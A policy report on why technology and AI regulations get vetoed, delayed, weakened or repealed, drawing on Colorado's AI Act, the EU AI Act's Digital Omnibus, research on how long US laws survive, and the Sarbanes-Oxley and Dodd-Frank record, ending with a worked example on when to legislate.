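# Why technology rules are delayed, weakened or repealed, and how to sequence AI rules that last

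## What counts as backlash, delay and repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on artificial intelligence. The law, SB 24-205, required companies that build or use AI systems for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These duties were to begin in February 2026. Legislators delayed the start to the end of June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before any company had to comply with it.

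Other technology rules have gone the same way, while some have stayed in force for decades. What separates the two groups, and can lawmakers order their work on AI so that good rules last? Loose vocabulary makes these questions harder to answer. Opponents of a change tend to call it a rollback and supporters a simplification, and either word can mean anything from a short postponement to deletion. Political scientists use the term "policy dismantling", which Gravey et al. (2019) quote as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy", but that definition is still too broad for comparing cases.

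Backlash here means organised or widespread opposition to a rule that aims to weaken or remove it. Backlash can cause a rule to be delayed, weakened or repealed, so it should be kept separate from those outcomes. Companies may campaign hard against a law and fail to change it. A legislature may also postpone a law because some office has not finished its preparations, even though hardly anyone campaigned against it.

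### Seven ways to undo a rule

A veto stops a rule before it becomes law, when a governor or president rejects a bill the legislature has passed. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety precautions for the most capable AI models.

Delay means moving the date on which an adopted rule starts to apply, without changing what it requires. Colorado's first step with its AI Act was only a delay. According to the law firm Akin in *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act* (2025), legislators met in special session in August 2025, failed to agree on amendments, and instead moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

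Non-enforcement leaves a rule's text and the date it takes effect unchanged, but officials do not act on breaches. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. In January 2025 the White House ordered the Attorney General not to enforce that law for 75 days. A later White House order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, set a further 120 days, although Congress had not amended the law.

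A court order can have the same effect against the wishes of the officials concerned. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), a cost note on the replacement bill, describes an order of 27 April 2026. A federal court told Colorado's attorney general not to begin enforcing SB 24-205, or any law amending it, until the attorney general had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in a pending case, X.AI v. Weiser.

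Weakening means changing an adopted rule so that it requires less or covers fewer people. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to how risky an AI system is, required companies to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act to require only that companies take measures to support such understanding.

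Repeal means removing an adopted rule, with or without a replacement. Colorado's second step was a repeal with a much lighter replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, and no longer requires impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly give individuals the right to be told that a system is in use, to get an explanation after an adverse decision, to have wrong data corrected and to obtain human review.

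Preemption means a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 preempted most state laws on commercial email, including a stricter California law that had not yet taken effect. The Trump administration has also sought to preempt state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that effort among the signs of unease about overregulation that appeared before Colorado repealed and replaced its law.

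One amending law can do several of these things at once. The EU's 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the rules for high-risk AI systems (those in listed sensitive uses, or built into regulated products as safety components) until December 2027 and August 2028. It weakens the AI Act by softening the duty on staff training and narrowing the definition of "safety component", which takes some systems out of the high-risk class. It also makes the Act stricter by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. According to its preamble, the extra implementation measures come "without reducing the level of protection". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, disagrees, and its paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026) is subtitled "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". EDRi's view is more convincing on staff training and the narrower definition.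 Whether the new dates also amount to a rollback depends on what happens next, but even a pure delay leaves some people worse off. Until December 2027, for example, a job applicant whom an AI system screens out cannot rely on the Act's high-risk rules.

A law's effect can change while its text stays the same. Pollex and Lenschow (2019) argue in *Many faces of dismantling* that in EU environmental policy this can happen through non-legislative acts, the technical measures that officials adopt under a law. A count of formal repeals will therefore miss some changes.

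### Making and changing a law

In the EU, the European Commission, the executive body, writes the first text. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can then each amend it, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same wording. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out up to three rounds, called readings, with no time limit on the first. Much of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, which are informal meetings of negotiators from the three institutions. The negotiators usually reach agreement early. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Parliament's own research office, puts the share of proposals adopted at first reading in 2019–2024 at 86%.

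Changing an EU law requires going through the legislative process again. To delay a rule, the Commission has to propose the change, and Parliament and Council have to agree on it before the original date arrives. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August.

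An EU regulation binds everyone directly, whereas a directive sets a goal that each country must write into its own law, so a directive can produce as many versions of a rule as there are member states. An EU law may apply from a later date than the one on which it enters into force. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) explains that this gap gives member states time to prepare. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages until 2028. This report uses "delay" to mean postponing the date from which a law applies.

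The EU also leaves much of the detail to others. For high-risk AI, European standards bodies write technical documents called harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A company may comply in other ways, but it then has to work out for itself what the law's general wording requires.

In a US state, legislators introduce a bill in one chamber, committees amend it, both chambers must pass it in identical form, and the governor signs or vetoes it. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows how quickly this can happen. The Senate passed SB 24-205 on 3 May 2024 by 23 votes to 11. The House received it that day and passed an amended version by 41 to 22 on 8 May, the last day of the legislative session. The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day. Bloomberg Government's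 *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and asked industry and others to use the long period before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions".

Congress works similarly, with the president in the governor's place and a two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto. State and federal statutes often leave details to an agency or attorney general, who writes binding rules. A later administration can revise those rules or stop enforcing them without a new legislative vote.

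### Four measures of haste

Any law looks rushed once it has failed. To test the common explanation that laws are reversed because lawmakers rushed, one has to measure haste without looking at how the law turned out. Four measures are available: the time from the first text to the final vote, the changes lawmakers made late, whether anyone assessed the costs, and whether the tools for complying existed on the day the duties began. Here they are for three laws.

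| Measure | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's 2026 replacement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text to final vote | 28 days | 11 days | 37 months |
| Late changes | Eight of nine amendments in the last week, one of them on the final day | Last amendment four days before the final vote | Rules for general-purpose AI still in draft 11 days before the political deal |
| Costs | Budget note that gave state agencies no money | Budget note that its authors marked as preliminary | Impact assessment in 2021, before the general-purpose rules existed |
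| Tools at the start date | Attorney general's rules unfinished two months before | Attorney general's rules due on the start date itself | No harmonised standard by the original date for high-risk systems |

The time a bill takes to pass is the measure people reach for first, but it easily misleads because the count starts when the bill appears and leaves out earlier work. Colorado legislators passed their replacement law in less than half the time they had spent on the original, according to the history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). But a bipartisan committee had already recommended the replacement's main changes, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and business. Passage times also need a baseline. EU laws that passed at first reading in 2019–2024 took 17 months on average,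 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The AI Act, which also passed at first reading, took more than twice as long, from April 2021 to May 2024 by the dates in the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

Even a long legislative procedure can leave important decisions until very late. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. On 28 November 2023, the Council's presidency circulated a compromise text for one, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), in which one definition read only "placeholder/will be added later". The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. The threshold in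 the final Act, one of its most consequential numbers, is 10<sup>25</sup>, which is ten times lower and so covers more models. After the deal, lawyers and translators had months to tidy the wording before the last votes.

Some governments assess the costs of a rule more fully than others. Colorado's analysts write notes on what a bill will cost the state, which is narrower than estimating what it will cost companies or save the public. Their note on the 2024 bill included no money for agencies because they assumed the bill did not apply to any existing state computer system. Software makers then built generative AI into ordinary office products, and the state's technology office had to start cataloguing them. The European Commission carried out a full impact assessment for the AI Act and put the maximum cost to companies at €10,000. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that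 the Commission has since conceded that several of its estimates may be too low.

Laws that undo other laws can fail this test as well. The Commission made no separate impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus on AI because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", though it estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The European Ombudsman has criticised the Commission for similar shortcuts on three other proposals that the Commission called urgent. For one of them, Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment, according to *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*. If haste makes laws fragile, it should also weaken laws that loosen or repeal rules.

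The fourth measure concerns what happens after the vote, and on it the slow law did no better than the quick one. The Commission asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023. The updated timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) shows that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that the first harmonised standard came out in October 2026. The AI Act therefore counts as slow on the first measure, late-changing on the second, fairly careful on the third and unready on the fourth, so whether it was rushed depends on the measure used.

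The gap between the first measure and the last is a problem of sequencing, the order in which obligations, supporting tools and enforcement take effect. This order doesn't depend on how quickly a law is passed. Legislators can deliberate for three years and still impose an obligation before the supporting tool is ready, or pass a bill in a month and delay its duties until the guidance is out.

### Durability and its limits

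In this report, a durable rule is one that stays in force, is enforced, and still serves its purpose after governments and markets change. Counting only years in force would score some rules as successes that don't meet this definition. The TikTok law stayed on the books while the Justice Department was under orders not to enforce it. A rule may also last because it requires so little that nobody bothers to fight it, or because removing it has become awkward. *When the Dismantling of an Ineffective Policy Becomes Increasingly Costly* (Bernauer and Knill, 2012) gives an example of the latter from German waste policy.

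Some rules deserve repeal. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The lighter law may do more for job applicants than the first would have, since companies may actually follow it, or it may give up the one duty that mattered. There is no evidence either way from the 2024 law, because legislators replaced it before anyone could observe its effects.

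## Finding out why a rule was undone

When a technology law is delayed, weakened or repealed, people tend to blame one of five things. Lawmakers may have written it in a hurry and designed it badly. Organised opponents may have gradually weakened it, a different party may have taken power, or a court may have objected. Or the economic mood may have changed, and politicians who had worried about harm started to worry about growth. Colorado's AI Act could illustrate at least three, since it passed quickly, businesses wanted changes and a company sued.

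Identifying why a rule was undone matters because the remedy depends on the cause. More drafting time can fix a design fault, but it does little about a new majority that opposes the rule. If the extra time pushes the final vote past an election, the law may never pass.

### How long US laws survive

Political scientists have measured how long US federal laws and programmes last, mostly with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The central measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that a law in force at the start of a year will be undone during that year. If 100 laws have a hazard rate of 5% every year, Congress undoes five in the first year and 5% of the remaining 95 in the second, and about 60 are left after ten years. Because the rate counts only laws that have lasted so far, researchers can check whether laws become less likely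 to be undone as they age. They can also include laws still in force, whose full lifespan nobody knows yet.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, and recorded terminations separately from restructurings. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarised its estimates in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of a programme's first ten years, there is a 4% to 5% chance that Congress will restructure or end it, including about a 1% chance that Congress will end it. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years. A steady 1% a year would have ended 18%, so the annual chance of ending must drop after the first decade, to something like 0.6%. As they expected, Berry and colleagues found that Congress cut or ended inherited programmes most often when its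 party make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that created them.

Outright repeal of a major law is rarer. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. No official list exists, so they compiled one from old newspapers and reference books, extending Ragusa's 2010 paper on landmark laws from 1951 to 2006. The two conditions that mattered most were a majority party whose members agreed with one another and a long period out of power before it won. Together, they had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015) gives the example of the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 after decades in the minority. For that majority, a rise of one standard deviation in party unity, which is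 large but not extreme, increased the estimated probability of repeal by 208%, enough to raise a 1% chance to about 3%. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

They also found that Congress repeals tax laws unusually often and repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends. Disagreement between the House and the Senate makes repeal less likely.

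Their book *Congress in Reverse* (2020) extends this work by sorting every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa's later summary of the book, explains that a new law can offer something to many members at once, whereas a repeal only lets them accept or reject a return to the old position. Single-party control of Congress and the presidency only weakly predicted whether repeals succeeded.

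Ragusa also reports little evidence that repeals come from honest attempts to fix defective laws, and calls politicians' claims to that effect "cheap talk". This is the closest these studies come to testing the bad-design explanation, and it gives that explanation little support. But legislatures usually repair laws by amending them, and the count of repeals excludes amendments. In 2017, Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but weakened it by cutting its penalty for going uninsured to zero.

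*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines how long significant federal laws last before Congress amends them. Laws passed by strong, united coalitions lasted longer in their original form than those passed by mixed ones. According to a summary of Maltzman and Shipan's later work in the grants database Grantome, Congress also amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government, when neither party controls both Congress and the presidency.

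This seems to conflict with another of Ragusa and Birkhead's results, which Patashnik described to the Niskanen Center. A law that the whole majority party supported is more likely to face repeal than one that half of each party supported, even if the total vote was the same. The two findings may both be right, since one concerns amendment and the other repeal. Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, and a compromise between parties probably leaves more issues for later Congresses to settle. A party-line law gives the other party something to campaign against. If so, support from both parties helps protect a law against repeal but makes amendments more likely.

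A law's age also affects its risk of repeal. Ragusa puts the greatest risk within ten years of passage, and Patashnik describes the risk as rising through that decade before it falls. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), a study of federal agencies, offers a reason for the rise. Closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned how it performs. That cannot explain Colorado's reversal, which came before the AI law applied.

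The later drop is harder to interpret. Laws may gain defenders as they age, or the weak ones may be undone first. Suppose that 50 laws each have a 10% chance of being undone each year, and another 50 each have a 1% chance. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After ten years it falls to about 3.5% because most of the weak laws are gone, even though none of the remaining laws has become safer.

All of these figures describe federal laws and programmes in one country, and many of the programmes hand out money, so their recipients will defend them. A rule that restrains companies may lack such attentive defenders, so a 1% annual risk of termination could be too low an estimate for AI law. The figures also leave out vetoes and delays.

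### The missing evidence on haste

The researchers report the effects of party control, disagreement between the chambers, subject matter and age, but not of how fast a law passed. No one seems to have estimated how passage time or the number of late changes affects a law's chances of survival. The claim that rushed laws fail sooner is therefore untested, at least in this literature, though it may still be true.

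Some historical evidence comes close. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) examines the congressional debates behind three of the largest repeal campaigns in modern US history. One campaign was against Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, which passed Congress easily and without hearings during the First World War and lasted until 1933. The Wagner Act of 1935, which gave workers the right to organise unions, also passed after very little floor debate, but its core is still in force. A clause in the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states forbid compulsory union membership took up no more than 1% or 2% of the debate on that law, and has survived every attempt to remove it. Congress debated the Affordable Care Act for months, and Republicans then spent seven years trying to repeal it.

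So a law passed after little debate can survive, and long debate does not always prevent later conflict. Four cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion, especially since Mayhew and Yan chose three of them for the fierce conflict that followed. They suspect that poor debate can lead to lasting controversy when a large audience is watching, but they call this conjecture.

### What a list of failures cannot show

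Choosing cases by their outcome causes problems in fields besides history. Suppose a legislature passes 100 laws, 80 of them in a rush, and later undoes 20. If haste makes no difference, about 16 of the 20 undone laws will have been rushed, and so will about 64 of the 80 that survive. The failure rate is then about 20% for both rushed and slower laws, but anyone who studies only the failures will find that 80% of them were rushed and may wrongly blame haste.

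Discussion of AI law is very prone to what statisticians call a selection problem. Colorado's act, California's SB 1047 and the EU's delayed high-risk rules are famous because they ran into trouble. Many legislatures pass a large share of their bills in the last days of a session, and hardly anyone writes about the hurried ones that worked. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and notice only the survivors. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik says the old saying that government programmes are immortal came from people who looked at Social Security and the interstate highways and never saw the programmes that died.

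Including laws that survived would still not show whether haste causes reversal, because the two can share a cause. A party that expects to lose the next election has good reason to hurry its laws through, and its successor has good reason to repeal them. Rushed laws would then be repealed more often even if slower drafting would have saved none of them. A fair test would compare laws passed quickly and slowly by the same legislature, on similar subjects and under similar political conditions.

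### Supporters, investments and enemies

Patashnik has the most developed theory of what happens to a reform after it passes. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argues that enacting a law only starts the struggle. He told the Niskanen Center that durable policies build coalitions with a stake in them. They lead people and firms to make investments that are hard to reverse and pay off only if the policy continues. They also divide opponents and weaken the institutions those opponents operate from.

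Investment is the factor most relevant to rules for companies. A firm that has already hired compliance staff and rebuilt its products gains less from repeal, and may not want a competitor to escape the same expense. But as Maltzman and Shipan note in the Grantome summary, people who expect a law to end soon will not spend money on complying with it. Doubt about whether a law will last can therefore contribute to its repeal, and companies learn to wait when a rule is repeatedly postponed.

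Patashnik and Kent Weaver of Georgetown University have also listed warning signs. The riskiest policies spread their benefits thinly over many people and impose large, early losses on a concentrated group. A law against algorithmic discrimination fits that description fairly well. Rejected job applicants are scattered and often don't know that software screened them out, while the companies that must change their systems know what it will cost. Timing also matters. Patashnik blames some of the Affordable Care Act's early unpopularity on its timetable, because people faced cancelled insurance plans and a new obligation to buy insurance years before the main subsidies began.

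Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements that people value. According to SoRelle's (2025) review, the book holds that opponents need a motive, the means to organise and an opportunity to act. On this view, the five explanations for a reversal can combine. Bad design can supply the motive, a trade association the means, and a new majority, a lawsuit or a recession the opportunity. Scholars do not understand well why courts take up some major laws and leave others alone, according to *Stepping on Congress* (Maltzman, Mark and colleagues, 2022).

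Patashnik avoided the worst of the selection problem by including policies that provoked no backlash, such as the rescue of the savings and loan banks. He also catalogued episodes of backlash in *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019, and Brown University's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* reports that the 2010s were a period of heightened conflict. This trend is weaker evidence than the case studies, because a newspaper count depends on what reporters noticed and how readily they used the word "backlash". SoRelle objects that the book defines backlash so broadly that it includes ordinary lobbying by groups protecting their money, which older theories already predict. SoRelle suggests keeping the word for reactions to a loss of status.

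The theory also faced a hard test in 2025. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy, and firms had built factories in response, many in Republican districts. Ragusa recounts that 18 House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal the act's energy tax credits prematurely. Congress nevertheless ended several of the credits early in a budget law of July 2025, though it left others in place. Supporters and investments evidently help protect a law, but three years of building them up did not stop a determined new majority from cutting this one back.

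### Questions to ask of any reversal

Each explanation predicts something that an observer can check, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Explanation | What to ask | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor design made in haste | Which provision caused the trouble, and when did lawmakers write it? | A late or unassessed provision failed, and the revision repaired it | The revision removed the rule's main duty, or similar rules fell after slow drafting |
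| Organised opposition | Who wanted the change, and what had they wanted before the vote? | The same groups made the same demands before and after, and got them | Opponents were few, or the revision went against them |
| Change of party | Who voted to undo the rule? | A new majority did, over the objections of the party that passed it | The legislators who passed the rule also voted to undo it |
| A court's objection | What did the court object to, and when? | The revision followed the ruling and dealt with the objection | Lawmakers had agreed on the revision before the case began |
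| Economic mood | What happened to other rules at the time? | Rules on unrelated industries loosened together | Only this rule changed |

More than one row will often fit, and dates can then help to tell the causes apart. Prohibition, whose history Mayhew and Yan assemble, is a good example. Some three dozen members of Congress warned during the debates that nobody could enforce it, and they were right. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and in 1926 the state legislatures gave eight times more money to enforcing fish and game laws than to enforcing the ban on alcohol. Yet the national ban stayed in place until the Depression made the tax revenue and jobs of a legal drinks industry attractive and the Democrats won the 1932 election on a promise of repeal. Prohibition was weak for more than a decade because it was badly designed, but it ended in 1933 because of the economy and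 the election.

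## Deciding whether to legislate now or wait

A legislature worried about a new technology can act at once on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody yet knows enough about a new technology's effects to say how it should change, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

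Knowledge comes late because early versions of a technology are still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only once companies have built products from the technology and people rely on them. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* uses Collingridge's account of electricity supply to show that control weakens for a different reason. Planners expected demand to grow and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra power, which seemed to prove the forecast right and made alternatives such as energy efficiency look riskier than they were. Technologies that need large investments, long lead times and special infrastructure are the hardest to redirect.

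Collingridge's advice for dealing with the dilemma was to choose courses of action that are easy to correct, keep alternatives open and keep looking for mistakes. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. But his advice applies to laws as well as technologies, since legislators also act on incomplete evidence. A legislature that can easily correct its mistakes has less reason to wait. Two American law professors, Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia, disagree about how such correction works in practice.

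### Laws passed after a crisis

Most major financial law follows a crash, so finance is a good field for studying laws written under pressure. In a presentation, Romano (2024) reported that financial crises and legislation tend to go together, and that laws passed after a crisis differ significantly in regulatory impact from those passed in calmer times.

Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that these laws are badly informed. Voters and the media demand action, so legislators who want to be re-elected have to act before anyone understands the cause. They reach for proposals that campaigners drew up earlier for other problems. The mistakes then last, because so many people can block a change to a US statute. Romano thinks handing the details to regulators doesn't help much, because it lets legislators take the credit if the rules work and blame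 an agency if they don't.

Romano's own evidence does little to support simply waiting, though. Central bankers began work in 1998 on Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, and approved it in 2004. They were experts working without the pressure of a banking crisis at home. Yet Romano argues that the Basel rules encouraged banks around the world to hold mortgage-related assets, and so contributed to the crash of 2008. If finance changes too fast for anyone to get the rules right the first time, extra years of drafting would not help much. Romano instead wants financial laws passed in a crisis to include a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

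Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, sees more danger in doing too little. Investors are numerous and scattered, while banks are few, rich and permanently organised, so banks win most contests over regulation when the public isn't paying attention. A crisis briefly reverses this, because an ambitious politician can rally the public behind reform. Once the anger fades, regulators soften the rules, enforcement slackens and legislators trim the law. On this account, legislators who wait for calm will pass very little. Coffee calls this cycle of reform and retreat the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it back to the South Sea Bubble, a British stock market crash of 1720.

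Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain errors, but expects the later phase of the cycle to remove them soon enough. He thinks a compulsory renewal vote would mostly help the industry, which could fight it when few voters were paying attention. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are organised too, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also finds Coffee inconsistent, arguing that the same regulators cannot both gut good rules and sensibly repair bad ones. But they could do both, because an industry that wants fewer rules will oppose good and bad ones, and may succeed against both.

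### What survived of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Both scholars make their case with the same two laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 followed accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, and tightened the rules on company accounts and auditors. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 followed the banking crash, and was meant to stop one bank's failure from bringing down others. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) covers most of the changes up to 2018.

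| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley: a new regulator for auditors, the PCAOB | Still sets audit standards in late 2026 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley: an outside auditor must check a company's internal financial controls | Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 and many newly public ones in 2012 |
| Dodd-Frank: stricter supervision of large banks | Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion in 2018 |
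| Dodd-Frank: the Volcker Rule, which bars banks from trading for their own profit | Took effect in 2015; Congress exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets in 2018 |
| Dodd-Frank: limits on bonuses that reward excessive risk | Regulators drafted rules in 2011 and 2016, and had adopted none by 2018 |

The rule on internal controls supports Romano's point about drafting. Congress copied it from a 1991 banking law, and according to Romano nobody analysed what it would cost public companies of different sizes. The PCAOB made it more expensive in 2004 by demanding a full audit, although the act required only that the auditor report on management's assessment. Coffee says the problem was fixed quickly, because the PCAOB relaxed its standard within a few years. Romano counts eight years before Congress exempted the smallest companies, in Dodd-Frank. Until then, the Securities and Exchange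 Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, kept postponing the audits for those companies, so the requirement never took effect for them.

The SEC has continued to narrow the requirement for an auditor's check. A rule by the SEC (2020) exempted certain low-revenue companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting about 1,600 more, which would cut the number covered by 58%, according to Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposed the plan in its current form. The companies that stay fully covered would account for 93.5% of the shares held by outside investors, according to the SEC estimate in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. But newly listed companies of any size would be exempt for five years. Georgiev's examples include GE Vernova, an energy business that split from General Electric and has about 75,000 employees.

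Coffee would expect as much, and the National Association of Manufacturers did request this type of relief in April 2026, according to its *SEC Proposes Significant Relief for Small and Mid-Size Companies*. But the audits also have organised defenders. Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, according to Umesh (2026), *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, and the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body, has publicly argued for strong controls. Sarbanes-Oxley gave auditors work and so a reason to defend the law, much as Patashnik's theory of durable reforms would predict. That may help explain why the rule has lasted so long for larger companies, whether or not the audits are worth their cost.

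The PCAOB has survived too, though it has retreated from some of its own rules. In 2026 it proposed to rescind parts of its 2024 quality control standards, including a requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In November the SEC approved an amended quality control standard, which takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

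Dodd-Frank's central aim, preventing banking crises, had less political support. Coffee calls it a "political orphan", because even the groups that usually speak for investors like easy credit. The act also required regulators to write about 400 rules, each of which gave the industry another chance to object. By the act's third anniversary, regulators had missed the deadlines for more than 60% of the required rules, according to the banking law scholar Arthur Wilmarth, who blames lobbying, lawsuits and threats to agency budgets.

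Some of the cuts were reasonable. Coffee says almost everyone now concedes that the $50 billion threshold was too low. But Countrywide, the largest US subprime mortgage lender before the crash, would have fallen below the new $250 billion threshold. Silicon Valley Bank was also below it, with about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and failed the following March. Other provisions had little to do with bank failures. One makes companies disclose how their chief executive's pay compares with that of ordinary staff. Most would no longer have to do so under the SEC's 2026 proposal (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Romano argues that legislators added such provisions because they knew a crisis bill was bound to pass.

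Romano's claim that crisis laws last fits Sarbanes-Oxley fairly well, and Coffee's claim that they are weakened over time fits Dodd-Frank. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy and Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, so haste does not explain why Sarbanes-Oxley has held up better. Sarbanes-Oxley also passed almost unanimously, whereas Dodd-Frank passed on a party-line vote, and Ragusa and Birkhead found that laws passed that way are more likely to be repealed. Two laws are too few to settle the matter, but bipartisan support seems to have protected Sarbanes-Oxley more than extra drafting time protected Dodd-Frank.

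Coffee also expected European rules to be safer from being weakened, because no single party can take control of the EU's institutions and lobbyists have more people to persuade. That expectation looked right for financial rules in 2018, but the EU's 2026 decision to delay parts of its AI Act suggests that this protection has limits.

### Should a law expire?

When legislators cannot agree on what to do with a law, it ordinarily stays in force, but a law with a sunset clause expires. The argument for accepting that risk is that legislators know more after a few years than they did when they passed the law in a crisis.

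Romano would set the expiry date five or six years after passage and write into the law the criteria for judging it. A panel of independent experts would then recommend renewal, revision or repeal, and both chambers would have to vote on the recommendation so that no committee could block it. In the late 1970s, 35 state legislatures adopted sunset laws for reviewing their agencies. The studies Romano cites judged the reviews a success on balance, although no major agency closed. Several states later dropped the reviews because part-time legislators had no time for them. Congress also made the federal derivatives regulator subject to periodic renewal when it created the agency in 1974, and has not abolished it.

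Others doubt the benefits of expiry dates. Kysar (2011), a tax law scholar, argues that they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, worried that a minority could end a programme that most legislators supported by blocking the vote to renew it. Romano would limit debate to prevent that. Another worry is that companies put off compliance spending when a law may lapse. Romano answers that financial firms plan over periods shorter than five years, but an AI developer deciding whether to build costly safeguards in a law's fourth year might well wait.

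Breyer's own proposal seems a better model for rules that protect scattered people from organised companies. Experts review the programme and legislators must vote on the recommendation, but the programme continues unless legislators decide to change it. This keeps most of the learning Romano wants without letting opponents end the programme through deadlock. *Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2014) looks to public hearings after a crisis to make use of reformers' energy.

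An expiry date can still be worth accepting to win votes for a law. Romano attributes the sunset clause in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to the need for votes, since members of both parties were uneasy about the police powers the act granted. Sarbanes-Oxley, passed less than a year later with hardly any opposition, has no sunset clause.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real law. Suppose a legislature cares about the next ten years. It can pass a law now that has a 20% chance of repeal each year, or wait two years and pass a better-prepared law with a 5% chance. (These are hazard rates, as in the survival studies above.)

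The early law is certain to be in force in its first year. The chance that it is still there in the second year is 0.8, in the third 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. Adding the ten chances gives the expected number of years in force:

1 + 0.80 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.26 + 0.21 + 0.17 + 0.13 ≈ 4.5

The later law has only eight years left, but it is much more likely to last through them:

1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 + 0.77 + 0.74 + 0.70 ≈ 6.7

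If the later law is certain to pass, waiting gives 6.73 expected years, over two years more than the early law's 4.46. If the later law might not pass, and its chance of passing is *p*, waiting gives 6.73 × *p* expected years. Waiting is then better only if *p* is greater than 4.46 ÷ 6.73, or about 66%.

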